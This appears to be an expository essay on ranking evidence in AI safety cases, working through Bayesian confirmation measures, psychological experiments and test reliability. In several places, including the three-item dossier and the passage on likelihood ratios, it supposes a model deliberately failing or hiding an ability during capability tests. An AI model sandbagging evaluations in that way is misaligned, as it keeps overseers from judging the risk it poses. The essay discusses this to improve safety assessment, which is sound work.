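# Can the strength of evidence in a safety case be ranked on a single scale?

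## What would it mean to rank the evidence in a safety case?

A safety case is an organised argument in which a company uses evidence to show that its system is safe enough for a particular purpose and setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms write safety cases for their regulators, and since 2024 developers of the most capable AI systems have taken up the idea. One case may draw on test results, expert judgement and design analysis. A single scale that ranked every item from strongest to weakest would be useful to reviewers.

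A single scale may not be possible, because people call evidence strong for different reasons. They may mean that it counts heavily in favour of a claim, that it comes from a source they trust, or that there is a lot of it. An item can do well on one of these and badly on another, and then it is unclear where it belongs on the scale.

### Where safety cases come from

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how other British industries followed after their own disasters: the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988, offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

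Before the change, regulators wrote detailed technical rules and firms complied with them. According to *Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024), firms concentrated on ticking boxes and paid less attention to understanding their risks, and the rules held back innovation in industries where the technology was changing. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal, and the firm chooses how to meet it and argues that it has done so.

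In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) place the burden of proof on the developer, assuming that a system is unsafe unless someone argues convincingly that it is safe. The argument has to be about outcomes, so a developer that followed every recommended procedure has not yet shown that its system is safe enough. In their sketch of a case for an AI model available to anyone with a free account, the developer must show that the yearly probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million.

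After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, a review warned that safety cases risk becoming a paper exercise. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries adopted them because they looked sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. In September 2026, according to The Indian Express in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new internal processes.

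### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers commonly divide a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, and evidence as an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that connects the two. The top claim is the safety conclusion, which the writers of the case usually break into smaller claims that are easier to check.

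Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot perform some harmful activity because it failed all 200 test tasks. The failures alone do not establish this. The developer also has to argue that the tasks resemble the harmful activity closely enough, that the testers made a serious effort to get the model to succeed, and that the model was not holding back. If the tasks turn out not to resemble the activity closely enough, the 200 failures support the claim much less, even though the test results have not changed.

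In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find that some of the early work on AI leaves out the argument connecting evidence to claims. They object to one published template that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. This omission matters for ranking because an item of evidence has strength only for a particular claim, and only if the argument connecting it to that claim is sound.

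Kaas and Habli describe the conclusion of a safety case as fallible knowledge, meaning that people can have sound reasons for believing it and still be wrong. Support for a safety claim therefore comes in degrees, which are usually expressed as probabilities.

### Prior, posterior and Bayes' theorem

Write H for a claim and E for a piece of evidence. The prior probability, P(H), is how probable the claim is before the evidence comes in. The posterior probability, P(H | E), is how probable it is once the evidence is in. The likelihood, P(E | H), runs in the opposite direction: it is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true. Bayes' theorem links them:

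P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The theorem is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 75 per cent is odds of 3 to 1. In this form the theorem reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence was equally likely either way, so it doesn't change the probability of the claim.

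Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model lacks a certain harmful ability. Testers give the model a task that requires the ability, and it fails. A model without the ability would fail 90 per cent of the time, since it might occasionally succeed by luck. A model with the ability would still fail 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because the testers worded the task badly. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.3, which is 3. The reviewer's odds that the model lacks the ability therefore rise from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent.

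### Confidence and confirmation

The same reviewer now assesses a different claim. The ability in question is so unusual that she is already 98 per cent sure the model lacks it, which is odds of 49 to 1. The testers choose an extremely hard task, which a model without the ability would always fail and a model with it would fail 98 times in 100. The model fails. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.98, or about 1.02, so the odds rise to 50 to 1 and the probability rises from 98 to 98.04 per cent.

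The second claim ends up far more probable than the first, although its test added almost nothing to that probability. Confidence is how probable a claim is given all the evidence, while confirmation is how much a particular piece of evidence raises that probability. A developer could truthfully report that it has tested for the exotic ability and is 98 per cent confident that the model lacks it, but a reader would very likely overestimate how much the test contributed to that confidence.

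Evidence can also make a claim much more probable and still leave it unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives an example from American mortality figures for 2000. A randomly chosen American had about a 0.9 per cent chance of dying that year. Learning that the person was 75 or older multiplies that chance by more than nine, which is a lot of confirmation, but raises it to only about 8 per cent.

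The distinction matters a good deal for safety claims because they are often generalisations, such as the claim that a model will never carry out a certain kind of attack. As an entry in The Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2005) points out, a single favourable case may raise the probability of a generalisation, but it cannot in general make the generalisation probable. Philosophers have used "confirmation" both for raising a claim's probability and for making it probable, which is part of the trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation traces a long line of scholars, from Keynes onwards, who identified the degree of confirmation with the posterior probability. On that reading, the nearly useless test for the exotic ability would count as excellent evidence.

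### What a single scale has to do

When people call evidence strong, they can mean three properties: confirmation, reliability and quantity. Reliability is how far one can trust a test or source to report the truth. On Kaas and Habli's account, someone knows that a system is safe only if a reliable process produced that belief. Quantity is how much relevant evidence there is, which differs from the number of items because items can overlap. A thousand runs of nearly the same prompt may provide little more information than ten. The three properties are related. For example, a test that often gives the wrong answer will tend to have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so its results will provide little confirmation.

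To put evidence on one scale, a reviewer needs at least a total order, which is a ranking where, for any two items, either one is stronger or they are equal. If X is stronger than Y and Y is stronger than Z, X must also be stronger than Z. In a partial order, some pairs of items can't be compared. If one item is better than another on confirmation, reliability and quantity, it is hard to see how it could be the weaker of the two. If it is better on reliability but worse on quantity, the two can't be ranked until someone decides how much reliability makes up for a given shortfall in quantity.

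A reviewer who wants to add scores needs more than a total order, because addition makes sense only if the distances between the scores mean something. Suppose she grades items as weak, fair or strong and gives them 1, 2 and 3 points. Two fair items then total 4 and beat one strong item. If a colleague uses the same grades but gives them 1, 2 and 10 points, the strong item wins. Their scales are ordinally equivalent, which means that they always put single items in the same order, but the reviewers disagree about whether two fair items outweigh one strong item.

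### One claim, several claims, several cases

How hard it is to rank evidence depends on what the reviewer wants to compare. Ranking is easiest when all the items bear on the same claim and she starts from the same prior each time. She can then estimate how probable the claim would be if she learned only that item. The higher that probability, the more the item confirms the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this principle a cornerstone of every probabilistic theory of confirmation. It gives a total order, provided that she can put probabilities on the evidence.

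Comparing evidence for different claims in one safety case is harder, because the claims start from different priors. Suppose one test raises the probability that a model lacks a harmful ability from 50 to 75 per cent, and another raises the probability that a filter blocks harmful requests from 98 to 99.5 per cent. The first test added 25 percentage points and the second only 1.5, but the first cut the remaining doubt by half and the second cut it by three quarters. Sensible measures can therefore disagree about which test did more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives the example of a student who passes an exam, which supports both the hypothesis that she took algebra and the hypothesis that she took geometry. The ratio of the new probability to the old is slightly higher for one hypothesis (1.88 against 1.42), but the ratio of the new odds to the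 old is far higher for the other (106.2 against 2.16).

Evidence is even harder to compare across different safety cases. On the Bayesian view, support is relative to what a particular person already believes, and two cases usually have different authors, reviewers and background knowledge. Vocabulary also varies, and Lee and colleagues note that two teams may mean substantially different things by "robustness claim". There is still demand for such comparisons, and they propose a shared registry of safety cases, partly to let oversight bodies compare systems.

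### Three items for one claim

A hypothetical dossier illustrates the most favourable of these situations. A developer claims that its model lacks the dangerous ability to break into a well-defended computer network without human help. The dossier contains three pieces of evidence, all of which support the claim.

Item A is a set of several thousand automated runs in which a program gives the model practice break-ins on simulated networks and scores the results. The model falls well short of the level that would cause concern. The doubt is about proxy validity, meaning how well a test task represents the ability that the claim is about. The practice tasks are short and tidy, whereas a real intrusion can take days of improvisation. If the tasks leave out something important, every run leaves it out. Developers have met this problem in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon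 models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed, and the company then paused access.

Item B is a handful of attempts by security experts to elicit the ability, which means to draw out something the model does not do when simply asked. The experts give the model better tools, rewrite its instructions and help it past mistakes, and it still does not get in. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that developers' own safety policies provide for tests like these, designed to bring out a model's full capabilities. The attempts are much closer to a real attack than the automated runs are, but there are only a few of them, and their value depends on the skill of those particular experts.

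Item C is one careful study by one team. The researchers look inside the network for the machinery that the ability would require, and they do not find it. If their method works, the result would hold even if the model deliberately does badly on tests, a possibility that neither the automated runs nor the experts could easily rule out. But it is very uncertain whether the method works. Lee and colleagues write that nobody can yet interpret the internal mechanisms of large neural networks in causal terms, and there is no second result to check this one against.

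Reviewers could disagree about which of the three is the strongest evidence for the claim. A reviewer who cares most about quantity will lean towards the automated runs. Someone who has seen a model fail a task and then pass it with a better prompt will probably trust the experts more. A reviewer worried about models that hide what they can do may think that only the internal study addresses that worry.

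## Do Bayesian measures of confirmation agree on which evidence is stronger?

Some disagreements about which evidence is strongest are about probabilities. But even if reviewers agreed on how probable each claim in a safety case was before and after each item of evidence came in, they might still disagree about which item was strongest, because philosophers and statisticians have proposed many formulas for turning these probabilities into a degree of confirmation.

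The formulas all measure confirmation, which Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, calls incremental support. Each can be set up so that the score is positive when the evidence makes the claim more probable, zero when it makes no difference, and negative when it makes the claim less probable. But Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, collected eight measures from the literature and found that no two were ordinally equivalent.

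### What each measure captures

The simplest measure is the difference between posterior and prior, P(H | E) − P(H), which is the number of percentage points the evidence adds. A rise from 10 to 20 per cent counts the same as a rise from 80 to 90.

The ratio measure, P(H | E) / P(H), is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the claim's probability. By Bayes' theorem, it also equals P(E | H) / P(E), so it compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable the reviewer considered the evidence without assuming the claim.

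I. J. Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, log [P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H)], where ¬H means that the claim is false. It measures how well the evidence discriminates between the claim and its negation. According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), Good and Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking codes in the Second World War. Bloomfield and Rushby want safety engineers to think about evidence in the same way. Good took the logarithm because it turns multiplication into addition. If two independent items each have a likelihood ratio of 3, together they have a ratio of 9, and the logarithm of 9 is twice the logarithm of 3.

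John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim used the same two likelihoods in a different formula:

[P(E | H) − P(E | ¬H)] / [P(E | H) + P(E | ¬H)]

The result always lies between −1 and 1. It rises whenever the likelihood ratio rises, so it gives the same ranking as Good's measure. Unlike with Good's measure, the scores of independent items can't simply be added. An item with a likelihood ratio of 3 scores 0.5, but two such independent items together score 0.8 rather than 1.

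Rudolf Carnap's relevance measure is P(H & E) − P(H) × P(E). It measures how much more probable it is that the claim and the evidence are both true than it would be if they were independent. It equals the difference measure multiplied by P(E), so a result that was very improbable beforehand gets a low score even if it is decisive.

Another measure, from the psychologist Lance Rips, is 1 − P(¬H | E) / P(¬H), the share of the prior doubt that the evidence removes. If evidence raises a claim's probability from 90 to 99 per cent, the doubt falls from 10 per cent to 1, so the measure is 0.9.

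Tomoji Shogenji's measure of justification is 1 − log P(H | E) / log P(H). A claim with a probability of 0.01 is two tenfold increases from certainty, so evidence that raises it to 0.10 provides one of the two and the score is 0.5. If subclaims are independent of each other both before and after the evidence and have equal scores, the claim that all of them are true has the same score. This matters for safety cases, where a top claim often amounts to several subclaims joined by "and". Suppose the evidence raises each of two such independent subclaims from 0.5 to 0.9, a score of 0.85. The probability that both are true rises from 0.25 to 0.81, which is also a score of 0.85. The likelihood ratio, by contrast, is about 12.8 for the joint claim and only 9 for each subclaim, so the joint claim looks better supported than either subclaim.

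### Three claims and several rankings

A safety case might make three claims. The evidence for claim A raises A's probability from 0.01 to 0.10, the evidence for B raises B's from 0.50 to 0.90, and the evidence for C raises C's from 0.90 to 0.99.

| Measure | A: 0.01 to 0.10 | B: 0.50 to 0.90 | C: 0.90 to 0.99 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.09 | B, then A and C tied |
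| Ratio | 10 | 1.8 | 1.1 | A, B, C |
| Likelihood ratio | 11 | 9 | 11 | A and C tied, then B |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 | A and C tied, then B |
| Share of doubt removed | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.90 | C, B, A |
| Shogenji | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 | C, B, A |

The measures rank A and C differently even though they use the same probabilities. In A, the probability that the claim is true rises tenfold, while in C, the probability that it is false falls to about a tenth of what it was. The ratio measure reflects only the change in A, and the share of doubt removed reflects mainly the change in C. The likelihood ratio is the same for both because the odds rise by a factor of 11 in each case.

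The table omits Carnap's measure because calculating it requires the probability of the evidence as well as the prior and posterior. If the evidence for B had a probability of 0.1 and the evidence for C had a probability of 0.5, B would score 0.04 and C 0.045, so C would rank higher. If both had a probability of 0.5, B would score 0.20 and rank well above C.

The disagreement over the three claims is not unusual. Crupi and colleagues give an example with four pairs of evidence and claim, in which the eight measures produce eight different rankings. Each pair comes first on at least one measure and last on at least one other.

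The choice of measure matters a lot in safety work, where many claims are fairly probable before anyone runs a test. On the ratio measure, evidence for a claim that starts at a probability of 0.90 scores at most 1.11, even if it proves the claim. Weak evidence that raises another claim's probability from 0.001 to 0.002 scores 2. A reviewer who ranked evidence by the ratio would therefore rank the weak evidence above the proof.

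### Where the measures agree

The disagreement mostly disappears when every item bears on the same claim and the reviewer starts from the same prior. If x is the prior and y is the posterior, the difference is y − x and the ratio is y / x. The likelihood ratio is the posterior odds, y / (1 − y), divided by the prior odds, x / (1 − x). The share of doubt removed is 1 − (1 − y) / (1 − x), and Shogenji's measure is 1 − log y / log x. When x is fixed, all five measures rise as y rises, so they all rank the items in the order of their posteriors.

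*A Note on Confirmation and Matthew Properties* gives this condition as part of the philosopher Roberto Festa's definition of an incremental measure. Under this condition, if two claims have equal priors, the one with the higher posterior has received more confirmation. All three items in the dossier about breaking into computer networks bear on the same claim, so reviewers who agree about the three posteriors will get the same order from any of these measures.

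Different measures can give different distances between items of evidence. Suppose the prior is 0.50 and three items, taken separately, would raise it to 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95. On the difference measure, the gap between the weakest item and the middle one is 0.15, and the gap between the middle one and the strongest is 0.05. With plain likelihood ratios, the items score 3, 9 and 19, so the second gap is larger (10 against 6).

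Other measures, such as Carnap's, do not fit Festa's condition at all. Suppose a claim has a prior of 0.50. A difficult study has only a 2 per cent chance of producing a clear favourable result, but that result would raise the claim's probability to 0.99. A routine test has a 60 per cent chance of producing a pass, which would raise the probability to 0.80. If both results occur, the study's result is clearly stronger evidence for the claim, yet it scores 0.01 on Carnap's measure and the routine pass scores 0.18.

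Three other measures from the list of eight also reverse the ranking, including Robert Nozick's, P(E | H) − P(E | ¬H), which gives 0.04 for the study and 0.72 for the test. These measures are closer to scores for a test than for a result. A reviewer deciding which test to commission might reasonably care that the study will probably produce nothing, but that no longer matters once she has its result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's "cornerstone" principle, that for a given claim a higher posterior means more confirmation, is therefore better read as a condition that measures of confirmation should meet than as a description of every published measure.

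### Arguments that depend on the measure

Fitelson (1999), in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity*, showed that many well-known arguments about confirmation hold on some measures and fail on others. These arguments depended on an unstated premise about which measure is correct.

One of these arguments concerns irrelevant additions to a claim. Suppose a model's failures on a set of tests raise the probability that it lacks a dangerous ability from 0.50 to 0.90. If we add an unrelated claim with a probability of 0.50, such as that the developer will make a profit next year, the probability of the joint claim rises from 0.25 to 0.45. Most people would say that the tests support the joint claim less than the original. The joint claim does get less support on the difference measure (0.20 against 0.40) and on the likelihood ratio (about 2.5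 against 9), but it gets equal support on the ratio measure, because both claims have become 1.8 times more probable.

Padding causes a different problem when the evidence is bad. If test results lower the original claim's probability from 0.50 to 0.10, the padded claim's falls from 0.25 to 0.05. The fall is half as large on the difference measure, and the likelihood ratio is closer to 1, the value for evidence that makes no difference. A developer could apparently make bad evidence look weaker by adding an irrelevant statement to its claim. Crupi and Tentori (2010) call this version of the problem more troublesome than the original and suggest solving it through the choice of measure. The ratio measure gives both claims the same value here, as it did for the good news, so a measure that handles both cases well has to treat favourable and unfavourable evidence differently.

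Broessel (2013), in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*, repeated Fitelson's exercise with more measures and got a stronger result. No single measure makes all the important arguments in Bayesian confirmation theory valid, so anyone who wants to keep them all has to use more than one measure.

### Attempts to single out one measure

If one measure were demonstrably correct, measure sensitivity would be a problem only for people who used the wrong one. Peter Milne argued in 1996 that the logarithm of the ratio is the one true measure of confirmation. A key premise of his argument is that if two claims make the evidence equally probable, the evidence confirms them equally. This seems reasonable because the evidence gives no grounds for preferring either claim. But the claim about the dangerous ability and its padded version also make the test failures equally probable, since next year's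 profits have no bearing on the tests. The premise therefore implies that the tests confirm both claims equally. Milne's supporters can accept this, but anyone who finds it absurd has a reason to reject the premise, and without the premise his argument doesn't establish the ratio measure.

Good's case for the likelihood ratio also rests on premises about what strength should depend on. He assumed that the strength of evidence depends only on the two likelihoods, and that a person who knows the prior and the strength can work out the posterior. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior for a given prior depends on the likelihoods only through their ratio, so two items of evidence of equal strength must have the same likelihood ratio.

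The second assumption rules out very little, because adding the difference to the prior also gives the posterior. Excluding the prior is what leads to the likelihood ratio, and there is some reason to exclude it. Suppose two reviewers read the same test result and agree that its likelihood ratio is 9. One moves from a prior of 0.50 to 0.90, and the other from a prior of 0.90 to 0.988. On the difference measure, the result was more than four times as strong for the first reviewer as for the second. It seems more natural to say that they saw the same evidence but started with different priors.

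However, the prior is harder to exclude from the likelihood ratio than Good's argument suggests, because a safety claim can usually be false in several ways. Suppose the claim is that a model lacks a certain ability, and a model without it would always fail a test. A model with the ability might use it openly and fail half the time, or hide it and fail every time. A reviewer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model with the ability would hide it will put the probability of failure, if the claim is false, at 0.55, and the likelihood ratio at about 1.8. A reviewer who puts the chance of hiding at 90% will get a probability of 0.95 and a ratio of about 1.05. The reviewers agree about how each kind of model would behave, but their likelihood ratios differ because they had different prior beliefs about the alternatives.

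Eells and Fitelson (2002), in *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, tested the measures against simple examples. In one, someone draws a card at random from an ordinary pack. Learning that it is the seven of spades raises the probability that it is black from one half to 1. Learning that it is some other card lowers the probability from one half by only 1/102. Eells and Fitelson conclude that a piece of evidence can support a claim far more than its absence would count against that claim. The two effects are equal in size on both Carnap's measure and Nozick's, so Eells and Fitelson reject both measures.

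The same card example counts against the ratio measure. Learning that the card is the seven of spades doubles the probability that it is black. Learning that it is black doubles the probability that it is the seven of spades, from 1/52 to 1/26. On the ratio measure, the support is therefore equal in both directions, even though a card's identity settles its colour, while its colour leaves 26 possible cards. Eells and Fitelson point out that the example works just as well if a very reliable but fallible assistant reports the card, so it does not depend on the evidence being conclusive.

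They also find it plausible that evidence should support a claim exactly as much as it counts against the claim's negation, since there is "only so much credence to pass around", but they admit they have no definitive argument for this. This requirement would rule out Shogenji's measure, which they do not discuss. When evidence raises a claim's probability from 0.50 to 0.90, that measure gives 0.85 for the claim and −2.3 for its negation.

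Of the five measures that Eells and Fitelson examine in detail, only the difference and the likelihood ratio pass every test. This doesn't help the reviewer with claims A, B and C much, because the evidence for B is the strongest of the three on the difference measure and the weakest on the likelihood ratio.

Crupi and colleagues propose that evidence that proves a claim should always score higher than evidence that does not prove its claim, and that evidence that disproves a claim should always score lower than evidence that does not. The difference measure fails this test. Suppose someone rolls a fair die. Learning that the result is a two proves that it is more than one, which raises the probability of that claim from 5/6 to 1, a difference of 1/6. Learning that the result is a one or a two raises the probability of a one from 1/6 to 1/2, a difference of 1/3. The difference measure therefore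 gives the inconclusive evidence the higher score. Of the eight measures Crupi and colleagues list, only Kemeny and Oppenheim's passes the test.

Someone who favours the difference measure need not find this convincing. The claim that the result was more than one was already very probable, so the evidence could not raise its probability much. The principle assumes that reaching certainty matters more than the size of the increase, which is what is in dispute.

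Fitelson had used a related point to argue for the likelihood ratio. Of the measures proposed until then, he said, only the likelihood ratio and its equivalents gave all proofs the top score and all refutations the bottom one, and also ranked evidence for a single claim by the posterior probability it gave the claim. Crupi and colleagues answered with a measure, Z, that also meets both conditions. When evidence raises a claim's probability, Z is the share of the remaining doubt that it removes. When evidence lowers the probability, Z is minus the share of the claim's prior probability that it removes, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.10 scores −0.8.

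They derived Z from the seven measures that had failed their test. They divided each measure's score by the score it would have given to a proof of the claim, or to a refutation if the evidence was unfavourable. All seven formulas then became the same one, Z. This suggests that the measures disagree partly because they have different maximum scores.

Z also satisfies a second principle. Crupi and colleagues hold that degrees of support should be symmetrical exactly where deductive logic is. If a card is an ace it can't be a face card, and if it is a face card it can't be an ace, so each should count against the other equally. On the difference measure they don't, because an ace lowers the probability of a face card by 12/52, but a face card lowers the probability of an ace by only 4/52. A jack must be a face card, but a face card need not be a jack, so here the support should be unequal.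 Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, like Z, satisfies the principle for these cards, but it fails in another example from Crupi and colleagues. One device reports whether a card is an ace, another reports whether it is a face card, and each is right 95 per cent of the time. A report of an ace and a report of a face card are almost incompatible, so each should count against the other equally. On Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure the ace report scores −0.37 against the face-card report, while the face-card report scores −0.33 against the ace report. Z gives −0.47 both ways. Z satisfies the principle in every case, and none of the eight older measures does.

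The argument is ingenious, but it does not establish that Z is the only correct measure. Crupi and colleagues accept that a reader may doubt whether inductive support has to follow deductive logic so closely, and they give another formula that satisfies the second principle but not the first. They claim only that Z does better than any other measure proposed so far, and they had just refuted a similar claim of Fitelson's by inventing a new measure.

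Based on these arguments, the likelihood ratio and Z are probably the two strongest candidates. They give the same ranking of evidence for a single claim with a fixed prior, but when the evidence is about different claims, they can rank it very differently. For example, the evidence for claim A ties for first on the likelihood ratio but comes last on Z, with 0.09 against 0.80 and 0.90.

### Do the measures answer different questions?

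Philosophers have argued for decades over which measure is right without settling the question, and some have wondered whether confirmation is a single thing. Broessel considers whether his result supports pluralism, the view that there are several notions of confirmation, each with its own measure. Festa and Cevolani observe that the measures rest on significantly different intuitions about what confirmation is.

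Pluralism fits the three claims well. A reviewer who wants to know which evidence changed the probabilities most, in percentage points, should look at the difference, and the answer is B. If she wants to tell colleagues with other priors how far a result should move their odds, she needs the likelihood ratio. If she wants to know which evidence removed the largest share of the risk that a claim is false, the answer is C. These answers don't contradict one another, because they answer different questions. Norton (2011), a critic of the idea that one calculus fits all inductive reasoning, grants that people who form and update their beliefs by the rules of probability will not reach contradictory judgements about evidence. Reviewers can follow those rules perfectly and still give different answers about which evidence is strongest if nobody has specified the measure of strength.

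A drawback of the pluralist reply is that a developer can wait for the results and then pick whichever legitimate measure makes its evidence look strongest. For claim C, the developer could truthfully report that its tests had removed 90 per cent of the remaining doubt, and a critic could reply, also truthfully, that they had raised the claim's probability by nine percentage points. Reviewers can avoid this by choosing the measure before the tests begin and saying what question it is meant to answer.

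Pluralism also doesn't make every measure equally useful for every purpose. Carnap's measure may describe how closely two things are connected, which is what Eells and Fitelson think he wanted it for. That is no reason for a reviewer to use it to compare results she already has.

### Which measure fits people's judgements?

Psychologists have tested which of the formulas comes closest to what people mean when they call evidence strong. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Comparison of confirmation measures*, Tentori, Crupi and colleagues (2007) used two urns, one with 30 black balls and 10 white, the other with 15 black and 25 white. For each of 26 participants, they secretly chose an urn at random and drew ten balls from it one at a time, without putting any back. After each draw, the participant judged how much the result supported or undermined the hypothesis that the balls came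 from the first urn, and likewise for the second.

The researchers could calculate every probability in this set-up exactly. The chance that the first ball is black is 0.75 with the first urn and 0.375 with the second. A black ball therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the first urn, and raises that urn's probability from one half to two thirds. Each measure predicts a score for every draw, which the researchers could compare with the participants' judgements.

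The original analysis favoured Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure over several rivals. Crupi and colleagues later compared the same data with Z and all eight older measures. For each measure, they calculated the correlation with each participant's judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match, and averaged it across the 26 participants. For judgements about the first urn, Z had the highest average at 0.76, then Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure at 0.74 and Nozick's at 0.73. The ratio averaged 0.62 and the difference 0.57. The posterior probability had the lowest average, 0.49, which suggests that people weren't simply reporting how probable each urn had become.

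Z's lead over Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure is small. Z predicted better for 18 of the 26 participants, but the difference in average correlation was not statistically significant for the first urn and only borderline for the second. The researchers were also testing their own measure on data they already had. Later researchers have not settled on Z. Mangiarulo, Pighin and colleagues (2021) chose a bounded version of the likelihood ratio to model how people judge the impact of evidence.

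It is also unclear how much the experiment reveals about rankings. A correlation of this sort can depend on the spacing of the scores as well as their order, so a measure can have a low correlation even if it orders the evidence correctly. Rips's measure may be an example. It is identical to Z for favourable draws, but its correlation for the first urn was only 0.55. The whole gap between them therefore comes from the unfavourable draws, where Rips's scores have no lower limit and Z stops at −1. The participants also only compared urns that began with equal probabilities. They never had to compare evidence for a claim at 1 per cent with evidence for a claim at 90 per cent, which is where the measures disagree most.

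In two other experiments, described in Mastropasqua's doctoral thesis, people could not be sure what the evidence was. The researchers attached a numerical probability to the evidence in one experiment and showed ambiguous pictures in the other. People's judgements still correlated highly with two Bayesian measures. *Bayesian confirmation and commonsense notions of evidential strength* calculates the measures from people's reports of their own beliefs, and identifies cases where the measures disagree about the same change in belief.

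In *Judging the Probability of Hypotheses Versus the Impact of Evidence*, Tentori, Chater and Crupi (2016) asked people to judge, from the same materials, both the probability of a hypothesis and the impact of the evidence on it. People judged impact more accurately than probability, and their impact judgements were more consistent when they were asked again later. The study did not test experts reading safety cases, but if the result holds for them, reviewers should probably say how much each item of evidence changes their confidence in the claim before they say how confident they are in it.

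Still, no measure in this family can explain certain experimental results, because the measures' only inputs are the probabilities of the claim and the evidence. *Determinants of confirmation* (Tentori, Crupi and Osherson, 2007) showed experimentally that people's judgements sometimes depend on more than these probabilities. *Second-order probability affects hypothesis confirmation*, by the same three researchers, found against even the weaker view that people use different standards for different subjects but follow the probabilities within each one. Second-order probability is uncertainty about a probability. For example, someone may put a likelihood at 0.75 because they have counted the balls in an urn, or because 0.75 is their best guess. The formulas give the same score in both cases, but people do not always judge the evidence to be equally strong.

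## How does the reliability of a test change what its result is worth?

A reviewer who doubts a test can score the result as though the test were sound and then mark it down for reliability. Or she can include her doubt in the probabilities by asking how likely the same result would be if the test did not work. In the second case, the likelihood ratio already reflects the test's reliability, so marking the result down as well would count the same doubt twice.

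Bovens and Hartmann give a simple model of how the second approach works in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002) and develop it further in *Bayesian epistemology* (2004).

### A test that may not be working

Suppose a developer claims that a model is safe in some respect, and a test of the claim returns either "safe" or "unsafe". With probability r, the test works and returns the correct result. Otherwise, it returns "safe" with probability a, whether or not the claim is true.

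If the claim is true, a "safe" result can come about in two ways. The test may work, which has probability r, or it may not work and return "safe" anyway, which has probability (1 − r)a. If the claim is false, only the second is possible. The likelihood ratio of a "safe" result is therefore:

[r + (1 − r)a] / [(1 − r)a] = 1 + r / [(1 − r)a]

| | a = 0.05 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9 | 181 | 19 | 10 |
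| r = 0.5 | 21 | 3 | 2 |

When a is 0.5, a broken test gives a "safe" result half the time. A "safe" result then has a ratio of 19 if the test is 90 per cent likely to work and 3 if it is 50 per cent likely. When a is 1, a broken test always gives a "safe" result, and the ratios fall to 10 and 2. A smoke alarm with a flat battery is an example. It stays silent whether or not there is a fire, so someone who suspects the battery is flat learns little from the silence.

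If the alarm goes off, however, the battery can't be flat. In the model, when a is 1, a single "unsafe" result disproves the claim, even if the test had only an even chance of working. The same test can therefore provide weak evidence for a claim and conclusive evidence against it, so a reviewer can't use one strength for both results.

She also can't rank results by r alone, because a "safe" result from a less reliable test can be stronger evidence. A test with an even chance of working, but which rarely returns "safe" when broken, has a ratio of 21. A test that is 90 per cent likely to work, but which returns "safe" half the time when broken, has a slightly lower ratio of 19.

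Claveau's *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* criticises the assumption that an unreliable source gives random answers. Many tests fail systematically. Suppose that a working test is always right, but a broken one returns "safe" for every unsafe model and for only half of the safe ones. If the test has a 30 per cent chance of working, a safe model gets a "safe" result with probability 0.65 and an unsafe model with probability 0.70. The "safe" result then counts slightly against the claim that the model is safe, which can't happen when a, the probability that a broken test returns "safe", is the same for safe and unsafe models.

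### Trust in the source after a surprising result

In this model the reviewer does not know whether the test works, so the result can change her opinion of the test as well as of the claim. Write h for her prior probability that the claim is true. A working test returns "safe" with probability h, since it does so exactly when the claim is true, and a broken one does so with probability a. By Bayes' theorem, after a "safe" result the probability that the test works is:

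hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]

This is lower than r whenever h is lower than a. An auditor who runs a new scanner over a million lines of old code and gets no warnings will probably suspect the scanner, because a broken scanner is more likely than a working one to give that result.

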